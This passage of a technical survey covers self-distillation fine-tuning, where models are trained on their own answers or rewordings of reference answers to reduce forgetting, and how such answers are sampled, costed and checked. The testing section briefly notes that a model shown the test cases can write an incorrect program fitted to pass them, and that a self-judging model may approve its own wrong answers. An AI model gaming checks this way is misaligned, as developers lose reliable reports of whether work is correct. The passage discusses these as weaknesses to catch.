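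In 2025 Gupta and colleagues combined the two ideas in Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning (S3FT), which follows the whole procedure with one attempt at each stage. *Mind the Gap* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same order with ten attempts at each stage. Wu and colleagues dropped any question without a correct answer from their sets of the model's own answers and reworded answers.

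| Method | Own answers sampled | Rewordings sampled | If nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSR | 1 | none | reference answer |
| Rewriting SDFT | none | 1 | reference answer |
| S3FT | 1 | 1 | reference answer |
| Zhao and colleagues | 10 | 10 | reference answer |
| Wu and colleagues, own answers | 32 | none | drop the question |
| Wu and colleagues, rewordings | none | 1 | drop the question |

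Most of the procedure predates the concern with forgetting. Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, the "Self-Taught Reasoner", in 2022. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning, and only the attempts that reach the right answer are kept. When the model fails, it gets the correct final answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it, which closely resembles rewording. The model is then fine-tuned on the reasoning that was kept, and the cycle repeats. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a simpler method that samples many answers, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest. Chen and colleagues describe training on a model's own correct answers as a typical first step when no human-written answers are available.

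These older methods aimed to make models better at reasoning, not to preserve their other abilities, and they used a model's own text because it was plentiful and easy to check. If the model never gets a question right, a developer trying to improve reasoning can discard it and look for others, but a developer teaching a fixed task may need that question.

### How many samples

If $a$ is a question's pass rate, as before, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent samples passes is

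$$1-(1-a)^k.$$

This is the question's coverage. It rises quickly for questions that the model often gets right and slowly for the others:

| Pass rate | 1 sample | 10 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 28% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 40% | 81% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |

If the model's pass rate on a question is 0.05, ten samples have a 40 percent chance of including at least one correct answer, and 32 samples have an 81 percent chance. Reaching 95 percent takes 59 samples, or 299 if the pass rate is 0.01. Taking more samples does not help with questions the model never answers correctly.

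The formula requires random sampling. S3FT uses greedy decoding, which gives the same answer every time, so a second attempt would add nothing. Wu and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model's usual answers more likely, so it can lower the pass rate on questions the model usually gets wrong.

Coverage of a whole data set depends on how pass rates vary between questions, so the average pass rate alone can be misleading. If a model always solves half the questions and never solves the other half, its average pass rate is 0.5, but coverage stays at 50 percent however many samples the developer takes. Wu and colleagues may have seen a similar effect. Llama 3 8B Instruct solved 59 percent of the MBPP test exercises in one attempt, yet 32 attempts per exercise covered only 57 percent of the training exercises. The two sets contain different exercises, and the paper does not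 explain the result, but the extra samples seem to have added far fewer exercises than the formula would suggest for moderate pass rates.

Taking more samples raises coverage without changing the distribution the model learns for each question, as long as the developer picks at random among the accepted answers. Each accepted answer is a draw from the filtered distribution $q$, and so is a random pick from several of them. In the earlier example, where the two right answers had probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the stored answer is the more common one 60 percent of the time, whether the developer took one sample or 32.

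The number of samples does change how much each question counts. If the developer drops uncovered questions, a question's average contribution to the first training step is

$$\big[1-(1-a)^k\big]\,\nabla_\theta \log a.$$

With one sample, this equals $a\,\nabla_\theta \log a = \nabla_\theta\, a$. Training then directly optimizes the average pass rate, and a question with a pass rate of 0.05 gets a weight of 0.05 on its $\nabla_\theta \log a$ term. The weight rises to 0.40 with ten samples and 0.81 with 32. If the developer instead keeps the question with a reworded or reference answer, taking more samples mainly replaces that answer with one closer to what the model would write.

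### Which accepted answer to keep

Zhao and colleagues pick one correct answer at random, which preserves the filtered distribution. They keep only one so that their training set has the same number of examples as in ordinary fine-tuning.

Wu and colleagues keep the correct answer with the lowest perplexity. Under this rule, the number of samples does affect what the model learns, because a larger pool is more likely to contain the model's lowest-perplexity correct answer. Suppose the two right answers in the example are equally long, so that the more probable one also has the lower perplexity. With one sample, the more probable answer makes up 60 percent of the stored answers. With ten it makes up 97 percent, and with 32 almost all of them. The developer gets low-perplexity text but loses most of the variety in the model's correct answers. S3FT's greedy decoding has a similar effect, since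 it produces only one answer to each question.

A developer can also keep every accepted answer, as Chen and colleagues did with five samples per question. This preserves variety and makes memorising any one answer less likely, but it gives easy questions more weight. With five samples, a question with a pass rate of 0.9 supplies 4.5 training examples on average, and one with a pass rate of 0.05 only 0.25. Limiting the number of answers per question corrects this imbalance, but sampling more often does not, because both numbers grow in proportion.

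### The mixtures that result

Gupta and colleagues applied S3FT to Mistral 7B Instruct on GSM8K, MBPP and Natural Questions, a reading-comprehension set in which some passages do not contain the answer. Zhao and colleagues used about 48,000 problems from NuminaMath-CoT, a large collection of mathematics problems with worked solutions. The training sets had the following composition, in percent:

| Model and data set | Own answers | Reworded answers | Reference answers |
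|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 49.5 | 42.1 | 8.4 |
| Mistral 7B, MBPP | 30.2 | 32.4 | 37.4 |
| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | 66.0 | 25.6 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, NuminaMath | 59.9 | 24.2 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, NuminaMath | 56.1 | 34.0 | 9.8 |

Of the 48,006 answers in the Qwen model's training set, 28,752 are the model's own, 11,620 are reworded reference answers and 7,634 are unchanged reference answers. The models wrote most of the text in every set, but the share of unchanged reference answers ranges from 8 to 37 percent. It varies partly with the tasks and partly with the number of attempts, since Mistral had only one attempt at each stage.

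Among questions that the model had already failed, rewording succeeded on 83 percent for GSM8K but only 46 percent for MBPP, where a program must pass every test. On the same NuminaMath problems, the success rate was 78 percent with Llama and 60 percent with Qwen. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-Math-7B follows instructions less well because it has had no instruction tuning. When Wu and colleagues used Llama 3 8B Instruct to reword the reference answers to all MBPP exercises, not just those the model had failed, 87 percent of the results were correct.

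The fallback answers are not a random sample of the reference answers. They belong to the questions that defeated the model twice, and they tend to be the least probable. Zhao and colleagues report the average log probability of whole answers in each group:

| Group | Qwen, reference | Qwen, stored target | Llama, reference | Llama, stored target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer passed | −184 | −83 | −193 | −128 |
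| Rewording passed | −281 | −259 | −342 | −303 |
| Fallback | −296 | −296 | −388 | −388 |

The table shows how much each group adds to the loss at the start of training. If we multiply the averages by the number of questions, fallback answers account for 29 percent of Qwen's initial loss, although they make up only 16 percent of the set. For Llama, they account for 18 percent of the loss and 10 percent of the set. The table does not show how improbable the answers are per token, because its figures are totals for whole answers and harder problems usually have longer solutions.

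The procedure replaced 84 percent of Qwen's reference answers but, by the same calculation, lowered the total initial loss by only 29 percent. For Llama, it replaced 90 percent and lowered the loss by 19 percent. Nearly all of Qwen's reduction came from its own answers, because the rewordings were only slightly more probable than the originals. A training set can therefore contain few fallback answers and still not be close to the model's own distribution.

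### Fallback or dropping the question

Dropping the questions that fail removes the most improbable text, but it also removes the questions the model could learn most from. This loss is clearest when the training is meant to teach a new behavior. Gupta and colleagues used SSR to teach Mistral to decline a question when the document it was given did not contain the answer. The starting model already answered well when the document did contain the answer, so it failed mostly on questions it should have declined. Dropping those questions would have removed reference answers that demonstrated the new behavior.

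Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, tested the choice directly on mathematics problems with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. A version of the model trained by reinforcement learning to reword answers produced acceptable text for 37,483 of 50,000 problems. They then fine-tuned the original model either on those alone or on all 50,000, with reference answers filling the gaps:

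| Training set | Mathematics average | General average |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.90 | 45.21 |
| Accepted rewordings only | 20.30 | 43.70 |
| With fallback | 21.12 | 43.17 |

Dropping the failures reduced the gain in mathematics by 37 percent (0.8 points) and the loss elsewhere by 26 percent (0.5 points). These differences are small, given that standard errors on individual benchmarks in the same study are mostly between 0.3 and 0.5 points. Training on the smaller set for the same two epochs also took a quarter fewer steps, which could explain some of both effects. The result weakly favours fallback when the task matters most and dropping when retention matters most.

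A compromise would be to keep the fallback answers but reduce the influence of their improbable tokens. Wu and colleagues' masking could do this, since a developer can apply it to only those answers, but none of these studies tested that combination. One version of Zhao and colleagues' method does something similar across the whole training set, multiplying each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token.

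### Training on the mixture

The methods use ordinary fine-tuning once the targets are ready, but their training settings differ so much that comparing results across papers is risky. Yang and colleagues trained for two epochs on most data sets and five on GSM8K and OpenFunctions. Zhao and colleagues trained for one epoch, and Wang and colleagues for two. Learning rates range from 5 × 10⁻⁶ in some of Wang and colleagues' runs to 10⁻⁴ for S3FT and rewriting SDFT.

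SSR and S3FT train for a set number of steps and keep the checkpoint with the best validation score on the trained task. For SSR and two of the three S3FT data sets, training ran for 5,000 steps with a check every 500. This validation score doesn't measure forgetting, so it can select a later checkpoint that is slightly better at the trained task but much worse at other tasks. A developer who cares about retention also needs to test the checkpoints on at least one unrelated task.

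Most of these experiments use LoRA, while Wang and colleagues train all the parameters. The evidence is mixed on which method causes less forgetting. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on GSM8K reference answers, its OpenFunctions score fell from 19.6 to 17.9 with LoRA and to 5.4 with full training. Wu and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction when they trained Gemma 2 2B on MBPP reference answers, with retention of −38 percent for LoRA and −32 percent for full training.

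In both studies, the gap between LoRA and full training was smaller when the training text was more probable. With reworded answers, the OpenFunctions score was 17.9 with LoRA and 16.1 with full training. With masked reference answers, Gemma's retention was within half a percentage point of zero with both methods. The choice of method seems to matter most when the training text is improbable.

To keep the targets current and limit forgetting, a developer can repeat the procedure with the current model at the start of each epoch, as Chen and colleagues did with the model's own answers. The model may then acceptably answer some questions that previously needed a reference answer, so the mixture should shift toward the model's own text as it learns. This requires another full round of generation and checking per epoch. Zhao and colleagues generated their targets once and left updating them during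 training to future work.

### What generation costs

Wu and colleagues measured how long each kind of training set took to prepare, in GPU time:

| Preparation | Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | Gemma 2 2B, MATH | Llama 3 8B, MBPP | Llama 3 8B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers (32 samples) | 12 hours | at least 2 days | 16.8 hours | at least 2 days |
| Rewording (1 sample) | 30 minutes | 39 minutes | 37 minutes | 29 minutes |
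| Masking | 5 minutes | 8 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 7 minutes |

Masking takes the least compute because the model only has to process each reference answer once. Generating one of the model's own answers takes roughly as long as generating one rewording, but own answers take much longer overall, mostly because more of them are sampled. On MBPP, they took 24 times as long as rewording with Gemma and 27 times as long with Llama, for 32 times as many answers.

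The absolute times also depend heavily on the software and on how many answers it generates at once, so the 12 hours for Gemma are a poor guide to how long the method has to take. For Llama on MBPP, Wu and colleagues needed about four seconds per own answer, including the checks and the perplexity calculation. Gupta and colleagues used vLLM, a program for fast text generation, and produced one answer to each of the roughly 7,500 GSM8K training problems in an hour on a single GPU, or about half a second per answer. Wang and colleagues reworded 50,000 answers with their 3B model in 1.4 GPU-hours, or about a tenth of a second per answer.

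Wang and colleagues also timed simplified versions of the methods with one attempt per stage. Rewording every reference answer took 1.4 GPU-hours. Having the model answer each problem first, and rewording the reference answer only when it failed, took 2.4 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning itself took 5.7. If generating an answer takes as long as rewording one, about three quarters of the problems needed both. Trying the model's own answers first saves time only compared with generating both for every problem.

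Making ten attempts per stage takes considerably more computation. Zhao and colleagues' settings for the Qwen model imply generating about 480,000 of the model's own answers and 193,000 rewordings to build a set of 48,000 targets. Checking can add as much delay as generation when another language model does it. For SSR, which used the larger model Mixtral 8x7B as judge, generating and judging the answers was the bottleneck. Training took at most 12 hours, while the complete cycle took up to 48 hours.

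A developer can avoid much of this by stopping at the first accepted answer. The average number of samples is then $\big[1-(1-a)^k\big]/a$, where $a$ is the pass rate and $k$ is the limit on samples. With a limit of ten, this is 1.1 samples at a pass rate of 0.9 and 8.0 at a pass rate of 0.05, so nearly all the sampling goes to the hard questions. Stopping early does not change what the model learns, because the first accepted answer is a draw from the filtered distribution. But it rules out Wu and colleagues' selection by lowest perplexity, which needs the whole pool of answers.

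## Having the model reword the reference answer

Ideally, a model rewording a reference answer keeps everything that makes the answer correct and changes only the phrasing, order and layout to what it would have used on its own. How close it gets to this ideal depends on the prompt, the subject and the size of the model.

### Prompts for rewording

Yang and colleagues use the same short prompt for most tasks. It contains the question and the reference answer, followed by an instruction to the model to write its own response with the reference "as a guide". For arithmetic problems, they change the wording slightly and add an opening line about thinking step by step, which steers the model towards a worked solution.

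Zhao and colleagues ask the model for a new solution instead of a paraphrase. They present the reference answer as a teacher's solution and tell the model to learn from it, then solve the problem again "in your own way". The model can choose a different method, but it also has more chances to make new mistakes.

Ren and colleagues gave the model examples of its own style. They had Mistral 7B answer training questions and saved two of its correct answers. Their prompt paired each one with the reference answer to the same question, then gave a new question and reference answer for Mistral to reword in the same way. The reworded answers passed a final-answer check for 91.2 percent of ECQA commonsense questions, 73.7 percent of GSM8K problems and only 24 percent of algebra problems.

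Training on the accepted rewordings raised Mistral's GSM8K score to 51.0 percent, compared with 43.4 percent for training on the reference answers. On ECQA, the model scored 69.0 percent with the rewordings and 68.0 percent with the reference answers. On algebra, training on only 240 rewordings gave 19.6 percent, slightly below the 20.6 percent from 1,000 reference answers but above the 17.4 percent from the reference answers to the same 240 questions.

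On ECQA, rewording also did much better than training on Mistral's own correct answers, which gave 58.6 percent. Ren and colleagues read those answers and found that many reached the right option through unsound reasoning. Trying the model's own answer first is therefore a poor choice when the model can pass the check with a lucky guess.

Small changes to the prompt seem to matter little. Yang and colleagues replaced "Using the reference answer as a guide" with "Refer to the reference answer" and repeated the training on OpenFunctions and on Dolly, a set of general instructions. The table gives scores in percent. The two safety columns show how often the model responded safely to harmful requests, first without and then with added text designed to stop it from refusing. For the win rate, GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

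| Training text | OpenFunctions | HumanEval | GSM8K | Safe | Safe under attack | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFunctions, reference answers | 34.8 | 9.8 | 21.5 | 98.3 | 87.3 | 35.5 |
| OpenFunctions, "Refer" | 35.7 | 13.4 | 27.4 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 68.5 |
| OpenFunctions, "Using" | 36.6 | 15.2 | 29.1 | 99.2 | 94.4 | 67.7 |
| Dolly, reference answers | 8.0 | 17.1 | 15.9 | 81.7 | 26.5 | 22.1 |
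| Dolly, "Refer" | 17.9 | 14.0 | 24.3 | 96.4 | 69.6 | 61.6 |
| Dolly, "Using" | 16.1 | 14.6 | 26.3 | 97.3 | 72.7 | 57.5 |

The "Using" prompt did better than "Refer" in nine of the twelve comparisons, but never by more than five points. Both versions beat the reference answers everywhere except on HumanEval after training on Dolly. The paper's main results for Dolly combine the two prompts, taking the ordinary safety rate and the win rate from "Refer" and the safety rate under attack from "Using". The prompts differ by only a few words, so the test doesn't show the effect of larger changes to the instructions.

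Ren and colleagues tried prompts that differed more, but used GPT-4 to write the answers. When told to restate the reference answer in its own words while pretending not to know it, GPT-4 produced GSM8K answers with a mean perplexity of 4.77 under Mistral, slightly worse than the references' 4.54. When told to set out the reference answer in steps but keep its words, it produced answers with a mean perplexity of 2.67.

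A prompt that gives lower perplexity can still produce worse training data. On algebra, the step-by-step versions again had a lower perplexity than the restated ones (2.65 against 3.51). But Mistral scored 21.0 percent after training on the step-by-step versions, barely more than with the original references, and 31.0 percent after training on the restated answers. This may be because a step-by-step layout adds many predictable tokens but leaves the improbable ones in place.

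### Two prompts, two distributions

The main weakness of rewording is that the model writes the text with the reference answer in its prompt but is trained to produce it from the question alone. A text that was probable when the model wrote it can therefore be improbable in training. Wang and colleagues identify this mismatch as the main flaw in existing methods. The extreme case is a word-for-word copy, which is easy to predict when the reference answer is in the prompt but exactly as improbable as the original given only the question.

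By the earlier formula, the distance of the accepted rewordings from the starting model is $-\ln a$ plus their divergence from the filtered distribution $q$. The first term is the smallest distance possible for a model that is always right. The second is the extra distance that rewording adds, and it grows as the reference answer changes which of the correct answers the model prefers.

In the earlier example, the model had two right answers with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and filtering its own samples gave a distance of 0.69 nats. Suppose the reference answer resembles the second answer, and that with the reference in the prompt the model writes the second answer 90 percent of the time and the first 10 percent. Every rewording is correct, but the distance rises by 0.55 nats to 1.24, because the second answer still has a probability of only 0.2 without the reference in the prompt.

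Zhao and colleagues' log probabilities show roughly how large the problem is in practice. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the log probability of the model's own answers was 55 percent closer to zero than that of the reference answers (−83 compared with −184), while that of rewordings was only 8 percent closer (−259 compared with −281). For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the improvements were 34 and 11 percent.

These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because the rewordings are for harder problems and a rewording that explains more steps has a lower total log-probability simply because it is longer. For example, if a typical reference answer had 400 tokens and its rewording had 500, the change from −281 to −259 would be a substantial drop in perplexity, from 2.0 to 1.7.

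In Wu and colleagues' perplexity measurements, which average over tokens, rewording helped much more with programming than with mathematics. This suggests that the weakness is real but depends on the subject.

A small rise in probability can still come with a useful gain on the trained task. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen with a loss that gives less weight to improbable tokens, and measured average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 36.6 to 38.8 percent when they used the model's own answers where those were correct, to 38.4 percent with only the accepted rewordings, and to 42.0 percent with both.

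### Training a model to reword

Wang and colleagues address the mismatch by training the model to write rewordings that are probable given the question alone. They freeze the starting model and train a small LoRA adapter on top of it. They use the adapter only to produce the training set, then fine-tune the original model without it.

For each of 50,000 mathematics problems, the rewriter produces ten rewordings of the reference answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO then makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward for one rewording is

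$$R = g\,\big(1 + \lambda_{\text{dist}}\, r_{\text{dist}} + \lambda_{\text{div}}\, r_{\text{div}}\big),$$

where the two $\lambda$ values are fixed weights and $g$ is a gate that is either 0 or 1. To pass the gate, a rewording must have the right final answer, which a program checks, and valid reasoning, which the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 judges. A rewording that fails gets no reward, however probable it is.

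The term $r_{\text{dist}}$ rewards probability given the question alone. The frozen starting model scores each accepted rewording by its average negative log probability per token, with the reference answer removed from the prompt. Wang and colleagues then compare this score with those of the other accepted rewordings of the same answer. If $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds their mean, the reward is

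$$r_{\text{dist}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{z}}.$$

An average rewording gets 0.5, and one that is one standard deviation less surprising gets 0.73. The last term, $r_{\text{div}}$, rewards variety. It uses text embeddings to measure how much a rewording adds to the average difference in meaning among the accepted rewordings.

This reward targets the right conditional distribution but doesn't reproduce the filtered distribution $q$. Like choosing the lowest-perplexity answer, it favours the most predictable accepted text, and the variety term only partly offsets this.

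Adding predictable text can also lower the average loss per token. One of the paper's example problems is to find the largest three-digit number in base 8 that is divisible by 7. The loss is about 0.74 for the reference answer, 0.63 for the untrained model's rewording and 0.44 for the trained rewriter's version. The trained rewriter's version is the longest of the three, although Wang and colleagues describe it as keeping only the essentials. It has six numbered steps, the first of which only restates the problem. If these losses are averages per token, its total loss is lower than the reference answer's only if it is less than about 1.7 times as long.

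Training the rewriter increased the share of rewordings that passed the gate from 66.3 to 75.0 percent for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, from 53.4 to 60.2 percent for the 1B version of Llama, and from 69.3 to 77.4 percent for Mistral 7B.

The ablations, in which Wang and colleagues removed or changed parts of the reward, are more informative than the overall result. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on each rewriter's output, using reference answers where a rewording had failed:

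| Reward | Passed the gate | Mathematics average | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 74.96 | 21.12 | 43.17 |
| Without probability | 74.58 | 20.73 | 39.37 |
| Without variety | 75.34 | 20.18 | 40.93 |
| Gate only | 78.25 | 20.07 | 39.23 |
| Probability and variety rewarded even for failures | 71.58 | 19.52 | 42.96 |

The rewriter trained only to pass the gate had the most rewrites accepted but preserved general ability the least. Its general average was below the 40.32 that Wang and colleagues got by prompting the untrained model, so adding more reworded answers was not enough to reduce forgetting. Removing the probability reward lowered general ability by 3.8 points while barely changing the pass rate, which is good evidence that the mismatch between the two prompts matters.

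The benefit of the variety reward is harder to explain. The final training set has only one rewording per question, which the rewriter produces by always taking the most probable token, so the fine-tuned model is never trained on the alternatives that earned the reward. The reward may keep the rewriter from using the same template for every question, but the ablation doesn't test this.

A rewriter trained only on mathematics also worked on logic problems and medical exam questions for the same starting model. On logic, 68.3 percent of its rewordings passed, compared with 56.7 percent from the untrained model and 70.2 percent from a rewriter trained on logic. In medicine, the corresponding figures were 70.5, 62.1 and 71.0 percent. After fine-tuning on the mathematics rewriter's output, the model's general average was 43.3 with the logic data and 43.2 with the medical data, about the same as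 with the mathematics data. Using a rewriter trained on medical questions raised the medical figure to 44.7. All three subjects have final answers that are easy to check, so the results may not extend to open-ended writing.

Training the rewriter took 38.2 A100 GPU-hours. Rewording and fine-tuning brought the total to 45.5 GPU-hours, compared with 7.1 for the version that only prompts the model. Reusing the rewriter on three data sets of this size would bring the average to about 20 GPU-hours per data set, but every new starting model needs its own rewriter. The breakdown doesn't list the judge's computation separately. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the model took 33.4 GPU-hours and preserved general ability equally well, but it improved the model's mathematics less.

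### A larger writer, or a failed answer as the draft

Very small models may be unable to reword answers reliably with any prompt. In *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined rewordings by small Qwen2.5 models. With every prompt they tried, average accuracy fell to about 60 percent, and 8.2 percent of the rewordings left out the reasoning.

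Their remedy is to have a somewhat larger model reword the reference answers. They choose the model whose rewordings have the highest total log probability under the small model, given only the question. Its rewordings must also be more probable than the reference answers and more accurate than the small model's own. Larger models from the small model's own family, Qwen2.5, met these conditions, whereas stronger models from other families wrote text hardly more probable than the reference answers.

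Total log probability does not reward padding, but it favours short answers, including those that skip steps. Wang and colleagues' average log probability favours long answers, so a developer comparing rewordings should look at both measures and at the length.

The model can also start from its own wrong answer. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill*, show the model this answer and the reference answer, and tell it to keep what is valid and correct the rest. They train on the revision only if it passes a check. The revisions resemble the minimal corrections that Ren and colleagues obtained from GPT-4, except that the model edits its own work. The model wrote the unchanged parts without seeing the reference, which should reduce the mismatch.

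Zhang and colleagues tested this with models that process images and text, on tasks such as counting objects and reading clocks. The revised answers had lower perplexity under the starting model than the reference answers. But a small model may correct little more than the final result. When Zhang and colleagues left the target answer out of the instruction, models with 32 and 72 billion parameters still repaired more than 94 percent of the failures, while a model with 3 billion repaired fewer than 3 percent.

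### Faults to look for

Some rewordings mention the reference answer or the task of rewording. Training on a phrase such as "as the reference solution shows" would teach the model to cite something it won't have when people use it. Wang and colleagues' prompt forbids such mentions. Introductory remarks are a milder version of the same fault. For example, one of Yang and colleagues' reworded GSM8K solutions begins with "Here is the response:".

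When the model copies the reference answer almost word for word, the training text remains almost as improbable under the model as before, and its errors remain too. In one Dolly example, the task was to sort a list of places into countries, states and cities. The model added an introductory line and bullet points but otherwise repeated the reference answer, including its claim that Tennessee is a city. Copying is appropriate when the wording is fixed, as in a function call, but the model can make such an answer worse by adding to it. In an OpenFunctions example, it repeated the correct call and then added an explanation, so a program expecting only the call could not run the output.

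The reasoning may also use a result before deriving it. In the earlier problem about a coat that costs $80 after a 20 percent discount, a bad rewording might be "The discount was $20, so the original price was $80 + $20 = $100." Every number is right, but the $20 is 20 percent of the original price, which the reasoning has not yet found. Training on this text teaches the model to state the missing quantity without working it out.

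Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied a more difficult version of this problem, in which a model sees an answer and must write the reasoning that leads to it. They scored the model's dependence on the answer by measuring how much more certain it became about each next token when it could see the answer. With a neutral prompt, the score was 47.5. Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end raised the score to 52.5, even though the reasoning then shared slightly fewer words with the answer. Having the model first write an outline of the steps, without specific values, lowered it to 33.3.

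Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on reasoning from the neutral prompt cut its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 70.0 to 33.3 percent. With the outline method it scored 40.0 percent, so visible answers probably account for only part of the loss. The reasoning came from a much larger model, and the training questions contained little comparable mathematics. In a smaller test on general questions, reasoning written without the answer led to a score of 45.2, compared with 44.0 for reasoning written with it. The risk should be lower when the reference answer already contains a full solution, because the model has less to invent.

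The model can add false claims when it rewords a correct reference answer. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the reference answer explains how to select part of a list in Python. The model's version adds that `a[-2]` returns the last two elements, when it returns only the second-to-last one. *RAFT* (2026), which describes a similar rewording method, calls such departures from the original meaning "semantic drift" and adds a filter to catch them.

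Finally, a rewording can lose details that the argument needs. In one GSM8K problem, James sends a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the task is to calculate how many pages he writes in a year. In the reference solution, he writes six pages a week to each friend, so 12 a week in all, or 624 a year. When Ren and colleagues had Llama 2 13B reword this, it wrote that James "writes 6 pages a week, so he writes 12 pages every week". Without "each friend" the sentence contradicts itself, but the final answer is still 624, so a program that compares only final numbers would accept the rewording. A rewording can also drop a caveat or an expression of doubt.

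## Checking that a generated answer matches the reference

The equivalence check can accept a wrong answer, which the model is then trained on (a false accept), or reject a correct answer, which is then discarded (a false reject). How often each happens depends on the type of check, the difficulty of the questions and what the developer counts as a match.

### Same meaning, correct, or as good

Papers on these methods describe the check differently. Gupta and colleagues (2024) ask whether the model's answer is "as good as" the reference. Gupta and colleagues (2025) ask whether it is equivalent to the reference, but they prompt the judge to decide whether it is correct. Many answers meet all three standards, but some meet only one or two.

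An answer can be correct without matching the reference. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, reviewed physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard exam questions. One question is about how long a material survives repeated loading, and answering it requires assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer uses ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice and gives a different result.

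An answer can also match a reference that is wrong. Of the 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer. A faithful rewording keeps such errors, as in the earlier example where the model repeated that Tennessee is a city.

An answer's quality is also separate from whether it matches the reference. In one of the 2024 paper's examples, a borrower asks what to do if their income has changed, and the reference answer is that they can ask for their loan payments to be recalculated. A fine-tuned model replied "Recalculate my monthly payment", a heading copied from the document. This names the right action, but it is a poor answer to the borrower. In the earlier example about registering a car, the model's answer was better than the reference because it specified that the insurance must be issued in New York State, a condition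 that appears in the document but not in the reference.

| Answer | Same meaning | Correct | As good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation with one million load cycles | no | yes | yes |
| Rewording that calls Tennessee a city | yes | no | yes |
| "Recalculate my monthly payment" | roughly | yes | no |
| Insurance answer with the added condition | no | yes | yes |

For mathematics and programming, it is usually enough to check that the generated answer is correct. The answer must also have the same meaning as the reference when the reference contains a decision that can't be inferred from the question, such as a company's policy, or when the model must learn to decline. For example, one question in the 2024 paper asks who first sang "Smoke Gets in Your Eyes", but the accompanying document doesn't contain the answer. The reference is therefore "unanswerable", but Mistral named the Boswell Sisters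 from memory. Even if that answer were correct, training on it would teach the model to answer when it should decline.

Even people find it hard to agree on whether two answers are equally good. When two people rated answers for the 2024 paper, their agreement on short factual answers was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On conversational answers it was 0.34, partly because some raters preferred short answers and others preferred detail.

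### Comparing final answers

The simplest check compares only the final results. For GSM8K, Gupta and colleagues extracted the last number from both the model's answer and the reference, and accepted the answer if the two were equal. This works if the result is the last number in the model's answer. If the answer ends with "so 66 pencils are left from the original 12 boxes", the check extracts 12 and rejects a correct answer.

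These rules mostly err by rejecting right answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested several of them on 8,000 model answers to mathematics problems. GPT-4o labeled each answer right or wrong, and its labels agreed closely with people's on a subset of 1,000. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, at least 99 percent of the answers these rules accepted were right, but the rules accepted only 86 to 93 percent of the right answers. On general science questions, they accepted only 35 to 58 percent of the right answers.

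*TinyV* (2025) found that 38.5 percent of about 226,000 rejected answers were correct. It traced most of these false rejections to differences in language, formatting and notation. For example, a rule that compares text treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different.

A checker's settings can matter as much as the choice of checker. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the same rewrites. Spaces and punctuation caused 93 percent of one configuration's failures. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) notes that a checker can also change the reference answer when converting it from text into a mathematical expression.

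False accepts are rarer, but a tolerance for rounding can cause them. One checker in Xin's audit accepted integers that were off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, accept numbers within 5 percent of the reference. That tolerance may suit a measured quantity in physics, but it would accept 104 in a counting problem whose answer is 100.

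### Running tests

The usual way to check a program is to run it. Each MBPP exercise comes with three test cases, and an answer passes if it gives the expected output for all three. This check accepts any correct program, however different from the reference, but it can also accept an incorrect one if the tests miss its errors.

If the task is to decide whether a number is prime and the tests are 7, 9 and 11, a program that checks only for divisibility by 3 passes all of them but would wrongly classify 8 as prime. An incorrect program is more likely to pass when the model can see the tests, as it could in the 2025 experiments, because it can write a program to fit them. Showing the model one test to convey the expected format and hiding the rest would reduce this risk.

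Gupta and Joshi report results for MBPP from Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026). The original tests accepted 15.3 percent of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these accepted programs were wrong, so the larger set also had errors. The false accepts were concentrated in a few exercises, and repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of them.

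Developers who add tests need to check those tests too. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 62 percent of the tests that a language model wrote to repair weak ones were defective and rejected the reference solution. If the reference program is correct, a safer way to add tests is to run it and the generated program on many random inputs and compare the outputs.

### Asking a language model to judge

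Open-ended answers have no final number to compare and no tests to run, so developers usually ask a language model to judge whether they match the reference. For reading comprehension, Gupta and colleagues gave the judge the question, the reference answer and the generated answer, and told it to reply only "True" or "False". The judge was Mistral 7B, the same model they were training. A model that misreads a passage when answering may misread it the same way when judging, and so mark its own wrong answer as correct.

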